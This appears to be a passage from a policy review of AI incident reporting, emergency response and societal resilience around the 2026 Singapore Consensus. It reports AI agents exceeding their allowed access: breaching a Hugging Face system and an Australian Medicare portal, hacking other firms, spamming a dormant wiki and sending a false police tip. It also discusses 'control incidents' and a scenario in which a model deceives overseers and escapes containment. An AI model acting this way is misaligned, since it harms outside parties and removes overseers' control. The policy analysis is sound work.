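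OpenAI notified EU authorities, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the breach, since it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

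The narrower reading fits the Act's wording better, because the Act's list of harms does not mention cyberattacks. The European Commission's non-binding guidance supports the wider reading, since it includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. It is also unclear how the rules treat failures during testing, before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, cep asks the Commission to clarify this.

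The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms. If OpenAI had no duty to report, its caution may have invited extra scrutiny, though it had disclosed the breach publicly anyway. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report in another case, known as "RubyGems". When the reporting threshold is unclear, companies must largely judge for themselves whether to report an incident.

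GovAI concludes that current laws don't reliably reveal incidents or ensure that anyone investigates them independently. It recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Reports from internal use would help with in-house systems, which are the hardest for outsiders to monitor. GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data, make an agent's actions easier to attribute, fix the failures they find and share the lessons. These proposals would have covered the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to decide whether it counted as serious harm.

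Requiring reports of near misses would create more paperwork. Frontier models may fail in minor ways thousands of times a day, and a regulator that received a report of every failure would have trouble finding the important ones. A near-miss rule therefore also needs a threshold, perhaps based on which safeguard failed.

### What delay costs

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox.

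During that month, the government did not know it needed to examine its own records, close the gap or check its other portals. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", so it probably did more harm to trust. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Wei and Heim suggest a phased deadline to avoid such delays. A company would send a short warning soon after it discovers an incident and add the details later.

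A deadline that starts at discovery would have removed only part of the delay. Under California's 15-day deadline, Australia would have learned of the breach roughly two weeks earlier, but OpenAI would still have taken just as long to notice it. Slow detection was also the main problem when an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of the problem in early October.

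### How far the aviation comparison holds

The Consensus models shared reporting on aircraft makers, but aviation's best-known voluntary system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, collects reports from individual workers. It has received more than 2 million since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to the protection it gives people who file reports. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone.

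AI companies have much weaker protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the report still goes to the office that enforces the law. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that reward early, honest reports.

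Protecting those who report incidents may not be enough to get companies to take part. American railways copied the aviation system, with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions also help to run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

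Aviation also has independent investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate the companies involved, which makes those companies more willing to cooperate. Cep notes that independent accident investigation in aviation also covers test flights, the closest equivalent to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI allowed METR to investigate, so AI has capable outside investigators, but they need the company's permission. GovAI found that the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

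A clear unit of failure is the hardest condition to reproduce. A plane crash has a time, a place and an identifiable aircraft, and regulators know how many flights landed safely. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same AI failure in many deployments is one incident or many. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, which could count as one incident, one per agent or 18,000. Governments could settle the question by convention, but shared data would be comparable only if they all chose the same one.

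### Proposals in autumn 2026

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that avoids some of these difficulties. According to Hoefer, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. A control near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. These definitions depend on what the agent did, not how much damage followed, so the Hugging Face breach would probably count. Companies can send reports to the agencies, but the guidance doesn't require them to. The White House's AI task force has separately said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and is designing a process for this.

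The international pilot that Singapore's prime minister proposed on 28 October would also be voluntary. It would include near misses and accept reports from people who use AI, both of which the EU and Californian laws largely leave out. The railway example suggests that the pilot's success will depend on how many developers join. A few large companies would be enough to cover much of the use of frontier models, so recruiting them would be easier than persuading 800 railways.

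The Paris declaration of 9 November covers incident classification and early warning. Critics object that it can't be enforced, and a declaration can't by itself oblige a company to report anything. This matters less for classification, because governments that describe incidents in the same way can compare their records without any power to punish. Early warning is harder without a duty to report, because a government can pass on only what it knows. Australia, for example, heard about the breach of its own portal a month after OpenAI did.

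## Responding to emergencies and making society resilient

The 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* raised three problems in emergency response for researchers to solve: how to isolate a compromised part of a system while its critical functions keep running, how to respond quickly without creating new weaknesses, and how to check emergency procedures against human error and against capable AI that might exploit them.

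### Stopping a system that others depend on

Suppose an electricity company uses AI agents to answer customers, schedule repairs and balance supply with demand, and the balancing agent starts to misbehave. Shutting down all the agents would stop it but might cause a blackout. The company needs to cut off that one agent and hand its work to staff or simpler software. This is possible only if engineers kept the agents separate from the start and somebody still knows how to do the job.

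A switch that lets one engineer halt every agent in seconds would let an intruder do the same. Requiring a second person's approval makes the switch safer but slower. Staff rarely use emergency procedures, so mistakes in them can go unnoticed for years. Drills will find some of these mistakes, but a successful drill with a cooperative system is weak evidence that the procedure would work on one that tries to avoid being shut down.

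*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, turns some of this into practical steps. It uses "super intelligence" where most documents would use "AI", and sets out ten practices in five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready |
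| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; shut down the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify government; inform the public |

Much of the preparation is limiting what an agent can reach. The agencies recommend giving it only the access its task needs, running it on single-use infrastructure, and allowing network connections only to approved addresses. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. They should also plan responses to particular scenarios, automate those responses, and run drills.

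The guidance covers only uninstructed actions. If a criminal hijacks an agent by hiding commands in a web page, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, so the hijacking is not a "control incident". The distinction is useful for working out causes afterwards, but responders may not know at first which kind of incident they are dealing with.

The guidance is also written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies ask developers to set up channels for outsiders' reports and to coordinate with affected parties. But a company under attack by someone else's agent can't switch the agent off or read its logs, so it depends on the developer, for whom the guidance is voluntary.

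Responsibility is unclear more generally. More than 400 people attended a US government workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as an area that still needs work.

### Preparing governments

Both editions of the Consensus cite *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

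In their loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to speed up its own research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model will soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's secure systems, but the company fears that a less cautious competitor will overtake it. Some worried employees don't know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Several of the paper's ten recommendations follow from this story. Officials would regularly interview staff at AI companies and place inspectors inside them, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. They would also run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. A dedicated unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. The government would write a plan for each scenario, specify what would trigger it, and test the plans in drills.

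Triggers matter because without them officials may lose time arguing about whether there is an emergency. For example, they might agree in advance to activate a plan if a model copies itself to an outside computer. A trigger has to be strict enough that false alarms don't lead officials to ignore it, but not so strict that the response starts too late.

Scenarios like these can expose gaps, such as the missing phone number, but they can't show how likely the emergency is. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that plausibility is enough reason to prepare. That argument is convincing for cheap measures like a hotline. Resident inspectors cost more and intrude more on companies, so the case for them depends more on how likely the emergencies are.

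The US guidance of 2026 includes drills, severity scores and government notification, but it assigns these tasks to companies. The government's own role appears in its AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine so that an AI system's failure does as little damage as possible to critical services (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

### Harm that spreads

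Emergency plans usually start from an identifiable event. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* warned that disruption from AI may instead come as a cascade of harms "rippling throughout society". Casper and Mindermann soften this slightly, expecting discrete harms in some cases and cascades in others.

For example, an AI-assisted attack might take down a payment company. Shops can't accept cards, people queue for cash, and a fake video of an empty vault convinces them that their bank is failing. The bank has prepared for cyberattacks on itself, and the payment company has prepared for an outage, but neither has planned for a bank run that starts with an attack on the payment company.

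The number of possible combinations of failures makes cascades hard to plan for. Ten essential services can fail in 1,023 different combinations, including 45 pairs. Shared suppliers make joint failures more likely. If three services each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together about once in a million. If those failures all come from one AI model that the three services share, they will fail together 1% of the time.

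Cascades also cross the boundaries between government departments, so Wasil and colleagues want each agency's responsibilities settled beforehand. But planners don't have to predict every path a cascade could take, because the same preparation can help with different causes. A town that can manage for three days without card payments is better prepared for a cyberattack, a software error or a flood.

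### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues that both editions cite, classifies such measures by how they reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them so that they do no initial damage, or remedy the damage before it grows.

Ransomware is a suitable threat to try this on. Criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, and AI can help them find a way in.

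| Type of measure | Example for a hospital | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Police arrest the gangs; governments restrict ransom payments | Many gangs operate from abroad |
| Defend | Staff install security fixes and use two-step logins | One neglected computer can let attackers in |
| Remedy | The hospital restores offline copies and sends patients elsewhere | Neighbouring hospitals need spare beds |

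The effects of the three types of measure multiply, because yearly harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage per success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on a country's hospitals, 2% succeed, and each success costs £5 million, for a total of £100 million. If AI makes attacks so cheap that attempts rise eightfold, the total becomes £800 million. Halving the attempts, the success rate and the damage per success would bring it back to £100 million.

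This calculation assumes that the damage from each attack is independent. If ten hospitals in one region go down together, there is nowhere to send the patients, and each attack does more damage than it would alone.

### The five goals of 2026

Casper and Mindermann list five goals for resilience. The broadest is to prepare for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats. This preparation covers both the supply chains an attacker needs and the aftermath of an incident. They think preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly urgent.

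For biological threats, upstream work includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Downstream work would include detecting outbreaks early and producing vaccines quickly. Casper and Mindermann report that models have passed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. These benchmark results don't show that a novice could make a weapon in a laboratory, but screening is useful either way because it also stops people who never consulted a model. Screening has to be global, since an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. The same reasoning applies to limiting access to precursor chemicals.

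For sexual deepfakes, the upstream task is to remove the capability from models, and downstream, platforms can take images down quickly.

Another goal is to help defenders more than attackers, often by building AI specifically for defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help either side. Defenders can release a fix to everyone at once, but attackers can study the fix to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. Research that gets fixes installed faster may therefore help defenders more than research that finds more flaws.

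Better incident reporting and response needs the shared records, drills and emergency powers already described. Another goal is public AI literacy, which means that people can recognise propaganda, scams and fake content. Researchers who test literacy programmes need to measure trust in real content as well as detection of fakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are fake, and a course raises the share of fakes that people reject from 60% to 80%, but also raises the share of real messages they reject from 10% to 30%. They would reject 10 more fakes and 190 more real messages. Teaching a habit, such as calling back on a known number, avoids this problem because people don't have to judge whether a voice or video seems real.

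The remaining goal is for institutions to recover from disruption, which requires backups, manual alternatives and practice in using them. *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* (Geller, 2026) reports that a trade group for infrastructure operators is already giving chief executives similar advice. The group described recent technology outages as a preview of a chaotic future. However, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that CISA, one of the agencies behind the October guidance, is rolling back services that support critical infrastructure.

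### The cyberattacks of 2026

Cybersecurity is the best test of these ideas so far, because AI changed the threat quickly and defenders already had established methods. New models abruptly multiplied the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software. Casper and Mindermann argue that resilience improves with repetition but that society gets few chances to rehearse, and they treat the period after Anthropic's Mythos model as practice for later generations of AI attacks.

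The vulnerabilities existed before the models found them, so finding more of them is good news if defenders fix them first. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, received more than a thousand fixes in one month. As of 3 November, British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

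Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, also from November 2026, reports the agency's view that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

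The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses rather than flaws that new models had just found. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, NCSC had predicted that AI would "almost certainly" increase attacks on systems that lacked security fixes.

This is encouraging for resilience, since defences designed before these tools existed still work against them. But the victims mostly needed to adopt measures that security experts had recommended for years, and better research would not have helped them much. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

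The hacking frameworks also show a risk in pursuing the offence-defence goal. They were originally designed for red-teaming, to help defenders, but ended up helping attackers.

"Nearly all" describes the attacks that the agency saw in autumn 2026, and organisations with weak security are probably overrepresented among them. The finding therefore doesn't show that good practice will stop attacks that use newly found flaws. If a company can install 50 fixes a month and 500 arrive, the usual advice becomes much harder to follow. A week after its reassuring finding, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), which warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

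### Institutions for AI agents

Some future harm may come from AI agents trading, negotiating and working with one another, without any attack. Casper and Mindermann note that tools for identifying agents are more developed than tools for detecting and remedying what they do wrong. They propose reputation systems, mediation, contracts and updated market rules for agents, along with "Model Specification Institutions" to give guidance on acceptable behaviour.

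Reputation deters cheating if an agent would lose more in future business than it gains by cheating now. Suppose an agent can make $50 by cheating a supplier and $10 from an honest deal. If word gets around and the agent loses its next 20 deals, cheating costs it $200. But if its owner can register a new agent for $1, the bad reputation disappears and cheating is profitable again. Reputation therefore depends on identities that are hard to discard.

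A contract can work without a long history between the parties. The agent's owner might place a deposit that the supplier receives if the agent cheats. If the supplier can prove only a quarter of cases of cheating, the deposit has to exceed $200 to outweigh a $50 gain. The same calculation applies to sanctions such as fines or exclusion from a marketplace. These sanctions have to fall on a person or company, because an agent has no money or freedom of its own to lose.

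A larger worry behind these proposals is that people could gradually lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which the 2026 edition cites, argues that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does more of the work and makes more of the decisions, institutions will need people less and may pay less attention to what those people want. Each step could be sensible for whoever takes it, since a company that refuses to automate may lose to one that does.

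Reputation and contracts do little about this. They make agents trustworthy to their trading partners, but an economy of honest agents could still leave most people with no say in it. Changes to market rules, taxes or voting might help more, but these are political choices as much as research problems. Casper and Mindermann doubt whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

### Singapore's case, and two objections

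Singapore has practical reasons to favour resilience. In her speech to the May 2026 meeting, Teo said that the country can't outspend the largest investors in AI and may never control the frontier of the technology. It depends on a few foreign companies for models it can't fully inspect, and may have little information when one fails. Her answer was to "build resilience, not fear". She wants people to learn how to verify information and recognise scams, and public institutions to have enough expertise to judge risks for themselves. Two weeks before the speech, Parliament had discussed Mythos and the protection of critical infrastructure.

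A small country can't make a foreign developer train a safer model, but it can prepare its own banks and hospitals, so the argument applies to most of the world. Teo was also promoting Singapore as a trusted place to build AI. Some of her examples, such as accrediting independent testers, are closer to prevention.

One objection to this approach is that developers may use resilience as an excuse for weak prevention. Suppose £10 million of harm could be prevented either by a developer spending £1 million on a safeguard or by the public spending £5 million on its own defences. The safeguard is better for society, but the developer saves £1 million if the public pays instead. Describing incidents as inevitable could make it easier for the developer to justify leaving out the safeguard.

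Casper and Mindermann reply that some incidents will occur even with safeguards. This is persuasive for open-weight models already in circulation, but weaker for models that companies have not yet released. Governments could address the objection by making developers pay for part of the damage or the preparation, so that developers still have a financial reason to use cheap safeguards.

The other objection is that "resilience" is too broad to measure or fund. DNA screening, scam awareness and market rules for agents have little in common, and Teo's speech adds jobs to the list. A government could call almost any spending "resilience" and never find out whether it worked.

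Funders can pay for specific abilities and measure the results, such as how long a hospital takes to restore its records in a drill, what share of companies install an urgent fix within a week, or how much stolen money banks recover. These measures work for familiar disruptions that organisations can rehearse, but it is much harder to define success for a programme against gradual disempowerment, which nobody can rehearse in the same way.
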